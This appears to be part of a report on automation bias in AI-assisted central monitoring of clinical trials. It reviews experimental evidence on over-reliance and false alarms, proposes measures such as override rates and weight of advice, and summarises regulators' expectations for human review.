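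### What makes over-reliance more or less likely

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report* that the size of the bias depends on the task, the interface design and whether people have to answer for their decisions. The effort of checking and correcting the software's output is one of the better-studied influences. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) paid 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each worker marked ten figures as right or wrong, and half of the workers also had to correct any they marked wrong.

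This small extra task made people less willing to object. They accepted more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). In trial monitoring, wrongly accepting a green light is more serious than checking a well-run site unnecessarily, because it can leave participants at risk for months, while the check wastes an afternoon. Extra paperwork for disagreeing could therefore do harm even if the total number of errors stayed the same.

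The type of error mattered much more than the extra task. Workers caught 82% of the figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those copied from the wrong row or column, but 31% of the errors they could see only if they understood the reporting rules. In one table the AI's figure was right but looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the rules, and only 21% of workers accepted it. Liu and colleagues also report that people defer more when advice is harder to check. A central monitor can easily confirm that a site's rate is below a threshold, but needs knowledge of the disease and the clinic to judge whether the rate is believable.

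The evidence on time pressure is mixed. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants ten seconds for half of the images. The AI's advice led participants to abandon 19 correct answers with the time limit and 19 without it. But the time limit raised the average error in those cases from 19 to 28 percentage points, and across all images it moved participants closer to the AI's estimates. Other experiments that they cite found less reliance on automation under time pressure. Heavy workloads also seem to contribute to over-reliance, although people with only one task over-rely on software too if the output is hard to check.

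Pathologists with more than 15 years' experience relied on the AI less than those with fewer than five, other things being equal. The difference was about 0.18 on a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI's estimate) to 1 (adopting it). People who were confident before they saw the AI's estimate shifted less towards it, while those who were confident afterwards had shifted more. A central monitor's certainty about a decision is therefore poor evidence that they checked it.

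In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The link may not be causal, because the researchers could not randomly assign scepticism and fewer than half of the workers had answered the questions about attitudes.

Accountability can reduce the bias, depending on what people are accountable for. In a later simulator experiment, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) found that students made fewer errors of both kinds when they were accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate tenth of their workers and saw no improvement, but the bonus was only 75 pence, and a chance of a reward is different from having to explain a decision. Neither result is evidence that central monitors would review more carefully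 if sponsors judged them on how quickly they closed risk signals.

When software is more reliable, its remaining errors can be harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues quote an earlier review by Lyell and Coiera, who found more automation bias with software that was constantly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. People who rarely find a mistake have little reason to keep looking. People also miss more targets when targets are rare in searches without automated advice. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to find tools in cluttered images, a task much like a baggage check. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when only one image in a hundred did.

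Better software can still reduce the errors that remain after review, even if reviewers become less careful. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and its reviewers catch 70% of those errors, which leaves 3% of cases wrong. If an improved system is wrong in 2% of cases but its reviewers relax and catch only 20% of the errors, 1.6% of cases remain wrong. That is about half as many as before, although the reviewers now contribute very little.

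### False alarms and distrust

People who receive many false alarms often start to ignore the true ones. James Bliss and colleagues (1995) gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About nine in ten students matched their response rate to the share of alarms that were true, answering roughly a quarter of them when a quarter were true. People who answer only a quarter of alarms will also miss three-quarters of the true ones, unless they can tell which are true.

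Sánchez reports on an independent test of a widely used American program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays and found that the program detected a third of sepsis cases and that only 12% of its alerts were correct. If staff matched that rate by responding to a random 12% of alerts, they would act on about 4% of all sepsis cases. Doctors and nurses would surely choose better because they can examine the patient, but they would still have to investigate about eight alerts to find one true case.

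People seem to become less responsive to reminders with repetition. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) found that 112 primary care clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a computer reminder with each additional reminder during the same patient visit. Acceptance also fell as the share of repeated reminders rose. The study was observational, so visits with many reminders may have differed in other ways. For a central monitor, a similar repeat would be a signal that reopens every month because a site's patients are unusually ill.

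False alarms do not always lead people to ignore warnings. Christopher Wickens and colleagues (2009) examined warnings of possible collisions at American air traffic control centres. Nearly half of the warnings were false, but controllers at centres with more false warnings were no more likely to ignore warnings. Controllers can see the aircraft on radar and judge a warning within seconds, whereas a central monitor may need a week and two telephone calls to find out whether a flag is false. Monitors are therefore more tempted to dismiss a flag unread.

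### Ranked lists and triage order

Much of the experimental work on ranked lists concerns search engines and tests members of the public. For *In Google We Trust* (2007), Bing Pan and colleagues had students look for answers using Google and secretly reversed the order of the results on some pages. The students still tended to choose links near the top, even when the descriptions showed that they were less relevant. But a central monitor has to find as many of the serious problems as possible, whereas someone looking for one good answer can stop once they find it.

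Few studies test professional reviewers, and the main ones are more reassuring. In a trial with more than a million women, Sian Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) varied the order in which pairs of readers worked through batches of screening mammograms. If readers became less attentive towards the end of a batch, pairs who read in opposite orders should have caught more cancers between them, but they did not. However, the trial did not test the main danger of a ranked list of sites, which is that nobody reaches the end of it, because the batches were not ranked by risk and readers had to finish every one.

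The best evidence on triage by risk comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard breast screening or screening with AI. In the standard group, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and usually only one radiologist read those with lower scores. Radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do and found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group (Sánchez). Cancers found between screening rounds, which include those the radiologists missed, were no more common in the AI group (1.55 per 1,000 women, compared with 1.76).

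The trial shows that professionals can safely spend less time on low-risk cases if the ranking is good. But a radiologist still looked at every mammogram, whereas a central monitor may never open the data for a green site. The researchers could also count missed cancers because these usually cause symptoms eventually, but no one may ever notice that a clinic is failing to record side effects.

Staff at a child welfare hotline in Pennsylvania do work that is closer to central monitoring. They decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate, with the help of a computer's risk score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) used a technical fault that had caused the system to show some wrong scores. Staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where they needed a supervisor's approval to override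 it. They did not know about the fault, but they could see that some scores did not fit the caller's account and the family's records.

The flags at the top of a ranked list are usually the most likely to be right, so a monitor who starts there sees the system at its best before reaching the doubtful cases. Beck and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment in which people who saw a system's strengths before its weaknesses relied on it more and made more errors. They found no such effect in their own experiment, where workers who first saw three correct figures did about as well on the next seven as workers who first saw three wrong ones. Three figures may be too few to build much trust, though, and a monitor who uses the same dashboard for two years has far more time to form a habit.

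None of these studies gave professional reviewers the same cases in ranked and in random order to see which problems they missed. That would be the most direct test of whether a ranked list of sites displaces judgment.

### What carries over to trial monitoring

In most of the experiments, people had seconds or minutes to make a decision, while a central monitor may have days. Lack of time is then less of a reason not to check, but the extra time only helps if the monitor uses it to look at other evidence. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, workers spent an average of 48 seconds on each of the later figures, and their total time had almost no correlation with their accuracy. A longer deadline makes no difference for the green sites on a dashboard if nobody plans to review them.

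Skitka and colleagues (2000) tested whether working in pairs reduces automation bias in a flight simulator, and found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as individuals did. The crews were students who saw the same instruments. Trial teams, which often decide together, can do better if their members bring different information, as the TEMPER teams did. A meeting where everyone looks at the same ranked list is more like the simulator.

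The common objection that the software in these experiments is wrong too often to be realistic is weaker for trial monitoring. In TEMPER, about one in five visits to low-scoring sites found a new critical problem. The rate of 12 wrong suggestions among 40 mammograms may be unrealistic for breast screening, but it is not so far from the rate at which a low score misleads a trial team.

Central monitors seldom find out that a low score was misleading, but they learn of false alarms when someone investigates them. Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that people check software least when it seems constantly accurate, so the same monitor could come to trust low scores too much and red flags too little. A study that recorded only how often monitors agreed with the software might miss both problems, because they would partly cancel out.

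The percentages from these experiments can't be applied directly to trial monitoring. The breast screening readers found 71% of the relevant cancers on their own, so their detection rate could fall a long way when the AI missed one. A central monitor without software could not study the data of a hundred sites closely and might never have noticed the clinic with a slightly low rate of side effects. If the software misses a problem like that, little is lost compared with having no software. More is lost when people already had a way to find the problem, such as a site monitor's worried remark in a visit report, but stopped looking because the software marked the site green.

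## How can a sponsor tell sound reliance from over-reliance?

A sponsor has to find out when the software was wrong, then check whether reviewers overrode it more often in those cases than when it was right. The overall rate at which reviewers agree with the software is the easiest figure to collect, but it doesn't separate these cases. Logs of what reviewers opened and typed can't prove that a review was careful, though they can expose carelessness. Frequent overrides aren't reassuring in themselves either, because reviewers may be replacing right answers with wrong ones.

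### Evidence from people who monitor trials and drug safety

No published experiment appears to have tested automation bias among central monitors. The closest experiment tested medical reviewers, who check patients' records for contradictions, such as nausea recorded as "mild" that put the patient in hospital. Purri, Patel and Deurell (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Accelerate Medical Data Cleaning*, gave ten experienced reviewers artificial cancer-trial records with planted errors. Each reviewer worked for 30 minutes with a spreadsheet and then for 30 minutes with software that used a language model to flag likely errors. They misclassified 54.7% of entries with the spreadsheet and 8.5% with the software.

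All three researchers work for Octozi, the company that makes the software. Every reviewer used the spreadsheet first, so practice may explain some of the gain. The researchers did not separately report how reviewers performed when the software was wrong.

The reported figures allow a rough estimate of how often the reviewers rejected the software's flags. The reviewers classified 224 entries with the software, and the published rates imply that 108 of these contained an error. The reviewers found 96 of the 108 errors and raised seven false alarms. In a separate test on the artificial data, the software alone found 97.5% of errors, and 77.2% of its flags were correct. At those rates, it would have found about 105 of the 108 errors and raised about 31 false alarms. The reviewers therefore seem to have rejected most of the false alarms and about nine correct flags, rather than simply accepting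 everything the software flagged.

That is encouraging about commission errors, but it is weak evidence about omission errors, because the software would have missed only about three of the 108. The software also put the entries most likely to contain errors at the top of the list. The error rate covers only entries that reviewers classified, so it would not include an error in an entry that nobody reached.

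*AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026) describes a similar experiment with site staff. Clinical research coordinators copied details from trial protocols into spreadsheets, once from scratch and once with an AI's answers already filled in. This design could measure over-reliance directly, by counting the wrong AI answers that coordinators leave in place. But checking a detail against a protocol is much easier than judging whether a clinic's low rate of side effects is believable.

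The evidence on drug-safety reviewers covers their attitudes more than their errors. *Trust but Verify* (Ball, Talal and colleagues, 2024) describes how FDA staff responded to software for assessing reports of side effects from drugs already on the market. The staff liked a tool that found duplicate reports, and one called it "a good second check". They were sceptical of a tool that estimated whether a drug had caused the side effect, partly because it could not use outside medical knowledge as they did.

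The difference seems sensible, since a person can confirm a duplicate by comparing two reports but has no quick way to confirm a cause. It could still reflect some under-reliance, although Ball and colleagues also concluded that tools for assessing cause were not accurate enough to use without expert review.

A newer FDA pilot suggests that over-reliance might arise in ambiguous cases. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI mean the “end of history” for pharmacovigilance automation?*, report that a language model was overconfident about these cases. It often classified reports as having enough information to assess the cause when human reviewers had decided they did not. They recommend testing how such output affects reviewers' decisions, which the pilot did not measure.

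### Why agreement rates mislead

Suppose a system creates 200 risk signals and suggests an action for each, and 190 of the suggestions are right. Two reviewers each override ten suggestions, so both agree with the system 95% of the time. The first is perfect and overrides the ten wrong ones. The second is careless and overrides ten at random, which catches an average of 0.5 errors (10 × 10/200) and has a 59% chance of catching none.

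The table adds a reviewer who accepts every suggestion and a suspicious one who overrides 80% of the wrong suggestions and 20% of the right ones. For every reviewer, the assumption is that overriding a wrong suggestion leads to the right decision.

| Reviewer | Agreement with the system | Wrong suggestions overridden (of 10) | Right suggestions overridden (of 190) | Right final decisions (of 200) |
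|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 95% | 10 | 0 | 200 |
| Careless | 95% | 0.5 | 9.5 | 181 |
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 190 |
| Suspicious | 77% | 8 | 38 | 160 |

The careless reviewer does worse than the one who accepts everything. If a sponsor worries about 100% agreement and asks its monitors for more overrides, their decisions could therefore get worse even though its report looks more reassuring.

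The suspicious reviewer makes the fewest right decisions but catches eight of the ten errors. This suspicion is worthwhile if accepting a wrong suggestion does more than 4.75 times as much harm as rejecting a right one (38 ÷ 8). That could easily be true if the wrong suggestions are to close signals at clinics that under-report side effects, and rejecting a right one only leads to an unnecessary phone call.

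The agreement rate is less informative than two override rates, one for cases where the system is wrong and one for cases where it is right. The careless reviewer overrides the system 5% of the time in both cases, so their overrides are unrelated to whether it is wrong. The suspicious reviewer overrides it 80% of the time when it is wrong and 20% of the time when it is right.

Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, uses these rates to separate a reviewer's ability from their caution. Sensitivity, written d′, measures how well the reviewer tells wrong suggestions from right ones:

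d′ = z(override rate when wrong) − z(override rate when right)

Here z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The careless reviewer has a d′ of 0 and the suspicious one a d′ of about 1.7. The response criterion is how much doubt a reviewer needs before overriding the system. A reviewer with the same d′ as the suspicious one but a stricter criterion might override 44% of the wrong suggestions and 3% of the right ones. This reviewer would catch about four errors and agree with the system about 95% of the time, the same agreement rate as the perfect and careless reviewers.

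Telling monitors to be more sceptical mostly changes their criterion, so they catch more errors but also reject more good suggestions. To raise their sensitivity, the sponsor has to give them better evidence, such as the site monitor's visit reports, or teach them more about the disease.

### Finding out when the system was wrong

Both override rates depend on knowing which suggestions were wrong, which nobody knows for certain in a real trial. The sponsor can estimate the rates by asking a second person to investigate a sample of the suggestions without seeing the first reviewer's decisions.

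Suppose a monitor accepts 190 of 200 suggestions and overrides ten. The second reviewer investigates all ten overrides and finds that four were justified. The reviewer also investigates 38 of the accepted suggestions, chosen at random, and finds one wrong. Because 38 is a fifth of 190, this implies that about five of the 190 were wrong. The monitor therefore overrode about four of nine wrong suggestions (44%) and six of 191 right ones (3%).

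A few cases can change these estimates substantially. If the second reviewer had found three wrong suggestions among the 38, the first rate would have been 21%, and if they had found none, 100%. A sponsor would need to combine results from several monitors or trials before drawing conclusions, and should be very reluctant to judge an individual on one sample.

The second reviewer can also be wrong. In one FDA study that Ball and colleagues describe, three experts judged whether a drug might have caused the reported side effect, and all three agreed on only 61% of the reports. Similarly, in trial monitoring, *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* reports mainly problems with patients' rights and administration, and it was not possible to judge afterwards how critical these were. If experts can't agree on the right answer, an apparent error by the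 software may be a matter of opinion.

Override rates also miss problems that the system never flagged. To measure omission errors, the sponsor can list the serious problems found at unflagged sites, from any source, and check whether the central monitor could have seen each one in the trial data. Suppose there were 12 such problems in a year, five were visible in the data, and the monitor had raised one of those five. The four missed problems are possible omission errors, while the other seven could not have been seen in the data.

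If a sponsor rarely checks unflagged sites, a low count of problems found there is hard to interpret. Checking a random sample of those sites is more informative than waiting for problems to surface.

### Comparing judgments before and after

A sponsor can check more directly by recording what a reviewer thinks before they see the software's output. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review of AI in thyroid scans, recommends recording a clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then counting how often the clinician's decision changed. Changes from right to wrong suggest over-reliance, and changes from wrong to right show the AI's benefit.

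Average accuracy can hide both sound reliance and over-reliance. The review describes an experiment in which 20 operators scanned the same five patients, and the accuracy of their biopsy recommendations was 69.8% before they used AI and 69.2% after. The averages could be this close because almost nobody changed their mind, or because many good and bad changes cancelled out.

For numerical judgments, researchers often calculate the weight of advice, which Rosbach and colleagues define as follows:

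weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a central monitor reviews a site's data and estimates a 30% chance of a serious problem. The software then estimates 70%, and the monitor settles on 50%. The monitor moved halfway toward the software's estimate, so the weight of advice is 0.5. Moving halfway is generally reasonable if the advice is independent and well-meant. Rosbach and colleagues report that people usually move only about 30% of the way toward the advice, although family doctors who used AI to assess cancer risk moved 54%.

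The formula is undefined if the advice matches the person's first estimate, and negative if the person moves away from the advice. An alternative formula divides the size of the person's shift by that shift plus the distance remaining between the final estimate and the advice. This keeps the result between 0 and 1 but ignores the direction of the shift. If the monitor had dropped from 30% to 10% on seeing the software's 70%, the original formula would give −0.5, while the alternative would give 0.25, as if the monitor had partly followed the advice.

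Neither formula shows whether the change was an improvement. A monitor who revises a judgment to match an excellent estimate is relying on it soundly, so the sponsor still has to find out what was happening at the site. Having monitors judge a few sites twice without software output would also help, since people sometimes change their minds anyway.

Recording a first judgment for every site would take up much of the time the software saves, but a random sample is enough for measurement. The sponsor can also plant test cases with known answers. In either case, monitors who know the sponsor is testing them may be more careful than usual.

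### What audit logs can show

Most monitoring software records who opened a signal, when they closed it and what they wrote. These logs are easy to analyse and cover every decision, so they are a good way to choose which reviews to investigate. For example, a sponsor should question a monitor who closed 40 signals in three minutes without opening any site data.

The team may have a good answer. It might have discussed all 40 in a meeting the day before, or traced them to one faulty laboratory import.

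Time per signal is an especially weak measure. In Purri and colleagues' experiment, reviewers averaged four minutes per entry with the spreadsheet and about 80 seconds with the software, yet they were far more accurate with the software. An unusually short time may still be informative if it is too short for the monitor to have read the data.

A record of which data the monitor opened is probably better. *Check the box!*, a study of AI that helps to select job applicants, found that how intensively people verified the AI's output influenced the quality of their decisions. But a chart that a monitor opened and barely looked at leaves the same record as one they read closely. If monitors learn that the sponsor counts opened charts, some will open more charts without reading them.

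Reasons copied from one site to another are a warning sign if the sites have different problems, but harmless if the problem is the same. This check would be almost useless if a language model drafted the reasons, because the model could produce a different and plausible explanation for every signal without anyone having thought about the site.

The log can also show how many signals a team closed without action. A low number is not necessarily good, because false alarms should be closed without action, and a recorded action may achieve little. Brosteanu and colleagues report that in some ADAMON trials, the response to monitoring findings was too weak to deal with systematic problems. A log entry such as "site contacted" would not show that weakness.

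A sponsor can run a stronger test if its logs include sites on both sides of a threshold. Sites with z-scores of −1.9 and −2.1 have almost the same evidence of under-reporting, but only the second crosses a limit of −2. Suppose that monitors contact 60% of the sites just past the limit and 3% of those just short of it. Because the data barely differ, the gap must come from the flag. Some of it may reflect a procedure that requires a response to every signal, so the gap would not prove that individual monitors are biased, but it would show how much the flag affects which sites they contact.

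Logs need to record what the monitor could see as well as what the monitor did. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026), a framework for validating AI agents in drug development, treats human review as a control that itself needs testing. Under this framework, review is effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm.

Burugupalli and colleagues give the example of software that ranks sites for a new trial. The software may read the protocol correctly and retrieve each site's past enrolment, but lose the information on current staffing when one component passes its results to the next. The ranking would then be misleading, and a reviewer who sees nothing else might have no way to notice. A log that records only the reviewer's approval would make this look like a human error. They therefore want records of the sources, intermediate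 steps and software versions behind each output.

### When overriding makes decisions worse

Some researchers have long argued that people should override formulas much less often than they do. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with simple statistical ones, on questions such as whether a prisoner would reoffend or a student would succeed. The statistical predictions were at least as accurate in nearly all of them. William Grove and colleagues (2000) combined 136 studies and found that statistical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. Experts did substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

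Meehl accepted that people should sometimes override a formula, for example when it predicts that someone will go to the cinema tonight but that person has just broken a leg. However, people make such exceptions too often. Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued in 1989 that experts who were free to depart from a statistical prediction usually did worse than if they had always followed it.

Recent medical research gives the argument some support. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomised trial by Everett and colleagues in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI did alone. People may also reject an algorithm for poor reasons. *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* cites research by Dietvorst and colleagues in which both experts and lay people preferred human predictions even after seeing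 that an algorithm was more accurate.

If accepting a wrong suggestion and rejecting a right one are equally harmful, overrides improve decisions on average only if more than half of them are right. That is hard to achieve when the software is right in 95% of cases. The stricter reviewer described earlier, who catches about four errors but rejects six good suggestions, does not achieve it.

But the argument holds only if the formula predicts the outcome well, and there is little evidence that site rankings do. A sponsor can seldom compare each prediction with what happened, as Meehl and Grove could, because it rarely learns about problems at sites it doesn't visit. The data inconsistency score isn't designed to predict serious problems, so a team that overrides it because the patients are unusually ill is supplying an explanation that the score isn't designed to include.

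Central monitors often have information that a formula based on the trial database lacks. For example, they may know that a coordinator has left, a hospital has changed its laboratory, or a country uses a different version of the protocol. But having more information doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In many of the studies that Grove and colleagues combined, the experts had more information than the formula and still predicted no better.

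TEMPER provides the only direct evidence on this from trial monitoring, and that evidence is mixed. Stenning and colleagues found no clear relationship between staff ratings of sites and visit findings, but a recorded "general concern" had modest predictive value.

The results may differ because the two measures captured different kinds of judgment. A rating requires an opinion about every site, including those the team barely knows, whereas someone records a general concern only when there is a reason, such as a worrying telephone call. General concerns also included objective problems that no other trigger measured. The difference could also be due to chance, and the study was too small to rule out a moderate benefit from the ratings.

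Dawes thought that experts are good at choosing and describing relevant evidence but poor at combining it, which a formula should do instead. TEMPER's "general concern" worked in much the same way. A person noticed the problem, and the software added a point to the site's score. Stenning and colleagues warn that such subjective assessments may be inconsistent, particularly when staff turnover is high, so whether a telephone call adds a point to a hospital's score might depend on which team member assesses it.

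## What do regulators expect of human review?

Regulators expect a qualified person to evaluate the output of monitoring software, and they expect the sponsor to decide what to do about serious findings and record the decision. Most of the detail is in guidelines, which have less force than law. The EU's AI Act names automation bias, but its human oversight rules probably don't apply to ordinary monitoring software. An inspector can therefore check whether a review took place, but has few rules to cite if the reviewer simply accepted the software's output.

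### What is law and what is guidance

The EU's Clinical Trials Regulation requires sponsors to monitor their trials adequately, to decide how much monitoring each trial needs by assessing its characteristics, and to take appropriate account of the international standard, ICH E6(R3). US regulations require sponsors to monitor trials of investigational drugs. If a sponsor discovers that an investigator is breaking the rules, it must promptly secure compliance or end the investigator's part in the trial. Neither set of regulations covers thresholds, scores or ranked lists.

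The details are in E6(R3). Its main text took effect in the EU on 23 July 2025, according to the EMA edition, and the FDA published its own edition as guidance in September 2025. FDA guidance is a recommendation, so sponsors may use another approach that satisfies the law. The guideline carries more weight in the EU because the law refers to it, but sponsors there may still depart from the detailed provisions in its annexes if they can justify the alternative and it achieves the same purpose.

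A second annex takes effect in the EU on 15 January 2027. According to EMA, it covers trials that take place partly away from the site, build on ordinary medical care or use existing health records. Sites in such trials are harder to compare. If patients at one hospital report symptoms through a phone app and patients at another wait until a nurse asks, the two hospitals will have different adverse event rates even if both do their work properly. A central monitor who doesn't know which method each site uses could easily misread the flags.

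### Who is responsible when a contractor runs the software

Suppose a sponsor hires a contractor that licenses ranking software from a vendor, and the contractor's central monitor closes the signal for a clinic that under-reports side effects. Under section 3.6.6 of the guideline, the sponsor is ultimately responsible for that decision. The sponsor also keeps every task that the contract does not specifically transfer, so if the contract covers running the dashboard but not reviewing its signals, the sponsor remains responsible for reviewing them.

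US law adds that a contractor who takes over a sponsor's regulatory duties in writing answers to the FDA for them as well.

The sponsor should oversee important work that it transfers to a contractor, including anything the contractor subcontracts, and should have access to the contractor's procedures and performance metrics. The guideline doesn't specify which metrics. A monthly count of signals closed on time would probably satisfy an undemanding sponsor, although it doesn't measure how often reviewers caught the software's mistakes.

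Under Section 3.9, the sponsor should assess how its own decisions about the trial affect participants and the reliability of the results, and should make sure that problems promptly reach someone who can act on them. One such decision is to visit low-risk sites every twelve weeks instead of every seven.

Section 3.10 covers risk management, and EMA includes computerised systems among the things that can create risk. For each risk, the sponsor should consider how likely the harm is, how easily someone would detect it and how much damage it would do. One such risk is that a central monitor misses a problem because the site is rated green. Such misses are fairly likely, judging by TEMPER's visits to low-scoring sites, and hard to detect, because monitors visit those sites less often. The damage could be slight or serious, depending on what the site is doing wrong.

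A sponsor that takes these criteria seriously would therefore list over-reliance on the software as a risk in the trial's risk assessment. But the guideline doesn't mention automation bias, so a sponsor could omit this risk without contradicting any particular sentence.

The sponsor should also review periodically whether its controls still work. Many sponsors would name human review as the control for software errors, in which case someone has to check whether the reviewers catch any.

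### Central monitoring in the guideline

Section 3.11.4 defines central monitoring as work by qualified and trained people, so having an AI agent close risk signals by itself would not meet the definition. The sponsor could still use the agent, but a person would need to evaluate the data.

Under the guideline, central monitoring "may support the selection of sites" for visits. This clearly allows ranked lists, but the guideline doesn't define when support becomes the decision. A team that always visits the top two sites could say the list supports its choice, and an inspector would find it hard to show otherwise.

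Several provisions are hard to meet with simple indicators alone. Monitoring should generally include determining whether sites report adverse events appropriately, which a green indicator can't establish. Monitors should also look for data that vary less than expected, the pattern that exposed the fraudulent site in the stroke trial. Indicators of missing data or late forms would not reveal this pattern.

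The monitoring plan should describe the tools and methods and explain why the sponsor chose them. Stating which problems a tool can find in the trial, and how the sponsor will look for the others, explains the choice better than saying that the contractor uses the platform.

According to EMA, a monitoring report should summarise what the monitor reviewed, as well as the significant findings, the conclusions and the action needed. This provision is the most useful one against omission errors. If a report states "reviewed the 11 red sites", readers can tell that nobody looked at the other 89, but they couldn't tell that from "reviewed the dashboard". The guideline leaves the content and frequency of reports to the sponsor's own procedures, so the sponsor can choose either wording.

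### Validating the software

Section 4 of the guideline covers data governance, including the validation of computerised systems. Validation means showing that a system does what its users need before they rely on it. The effort should match the risk, so software that affects participants' safety needs more testing than software that books hotel rooms for site monitors. The sponsor or other responsible party should validate the trial-specific settings as well as the standard product, and control and test later changes.

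This covers many of the choices behind a ranking. If a team raises the weight of one trigger from 1 to 4 halfway through a trial, a record should show who changed it and why, and someone should check that the new total is correct.

How much validation proves depends on how the sponsor words the software's intended purpose. If the purpose is "to rank sites by data inconsistency score", a tester can validate the system by recalculating the scores and confirming the order. Validating software meant "to identify the sites most likely to have serious problems" also requires evidence that high-ranked sites have more problems. Sponsors have an incentive to choose the first wording. Good validation records may therefore show that the software produces the intended ranking but contain no evidence that the ranking is useful.

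### Does the FDA's draft AI guidance cover a tool that allocates visits?

FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) proposes a method for judging whether an AI model is trustworthy enough for a particular use in drug development. It was still a draft in June 2026, according to FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, and no final version appears to have come out since.

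It is unclear when one will. The commissioner who championed AI at the FDA has left, as has its chief AI officer, and *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports uncertainty about how quickly the agency's plans will move. The FDA's drug centre also plans guidance on software assurance for AI-based systems in clinical investigations, according to *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more*, a July 2026 article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff. That guidance could be more relevant to central monitoring than the 2025 draft. It may be listed under "super intelligence", which the agency now uses in place of "artificial intelligence" because of an executive order, according to FDA (2026).

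The 2025 draft covers AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It excludes AI used for "operational efficiencies", such as resource allocation. A tool that selects which hospitals get a visit allocates resources, so a vendor might reasonably think it falls outside the draft.

But the exclusion applies only if the use does not affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. A footnote also counts some actions that sponsors take under the FDA's authority as regulatory decisions, and gives the rules on investigational drugs as an example. Monitoring is one of the duties in those rules.

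Whether the exclusion applies seems to depend on how the sponsor uses the tool. If every site gets a visit every six weeks and the ranking only determines who goes first, the exclusion probably applies. If a low rank means that a site waits twelve weeks and gets a shorter visit, the exclusion is harder to justify, because a wrong rank could affect a participant. Neither of the draft's two worked examples concerns site monitoring, and the FDA encourages sponsors who are unsure about the scope to ask early.

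If the draft does apply, the sponsor defines the question the model helps to answer and the model's role, then rates the risk. The rating combines model influence (how much the model's evidence counts compared with other evidence) and decision consequence (how serious a wrong decision would be, including how likely the harm is).

In the draft's clinical example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay in hospital for 24 hours. The risk is high because the model's influence on the decision and the consequences of an error are both high. Using a site ranking to decide which sites can go twelve weeks without a visit is much the same. A wrong decision there usually does less immediate harm, but it can affect many participants.

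The other example is a system that photographs vials of an injectable drug to check that they contain the right amount. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is high. But the manufacturer also measures a sample of vials from every batch, so the model's influence is low and the overall risk is medium. A sponsor could reduce the influence of a ranking in the same way, by also visiting a few low-ranked sites.

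Human review also reduces the software's influence, but only if the reviewer considers other evidence. If a central monitor accepts every suggestion without opening the site's data, the software's output in effect determines the decision, and the sponsor should rate its influence as high even if the procedure manual assigns the decision to a person. The override rates described in the previous section would help the sponsor choose an accurate rating.

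### Testing people and software together

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the EMA released ten short joint principles for good AI practice in drug development. FDA (2026) presented them as a foundation for good practice, and they create no duties. The eighth principle calls for assessments of "the complete system including human-AI interactions", with data and measures that suit the intended use (EMA, *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development*, 2026).

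For a ranking tool, this means testing both the ranking and the choices central monitors make with it. Suppose a sponsor runs this test on a finished trial with 100 sites, where auditors visited every site and found serious problems at 20. Central monitors have to choose 20 sites to visit. Without the ranking, they pick seven of the problem sites. The software's top 20 includes nine, and the monitors also pick nine when they use the ranking.

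Going from seven problem sites to nine is an improvement. But suppose the monitors simply copied the software's list, and only four of their original seven sites were among its nine. They then lost three problem sites they would have found by themselves. Together, the monitors and the software had identified 12 (7 + 9 − 4), so a team that combined the two well might have visited up to 12. Testing the software alone could not reveal this loss, and neither could simply comparing the monitors' results before and after they got the ranking.

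Few sponsors have a trial in which auditors visited every site. They could plant problems instead, but a clinic's poor habits are harder to imitate than a wrong digit.

Other principles also apply to rankings. The fourth calls for a clear context of use, which a sponsor would struggle to show if it had copied its thresholds from a different kind of trial. The ninth calls for scheduled monitoring and periodic re-evaluation of the AI. Under the tenth, users should get plain information about performance and limitations. A central monitor should know, for example, that the software flags smaller differences at large sites than at small ones, and that grey may mean missing data.

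### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, override that output and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely or over-rely automatically on the output (automation bias). Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

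Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement, because a central monitor could know about the bias and still accept 40 suggestions unread. Even then, the provider could have met its obligation if the monitor was able to check and override the suggestions.

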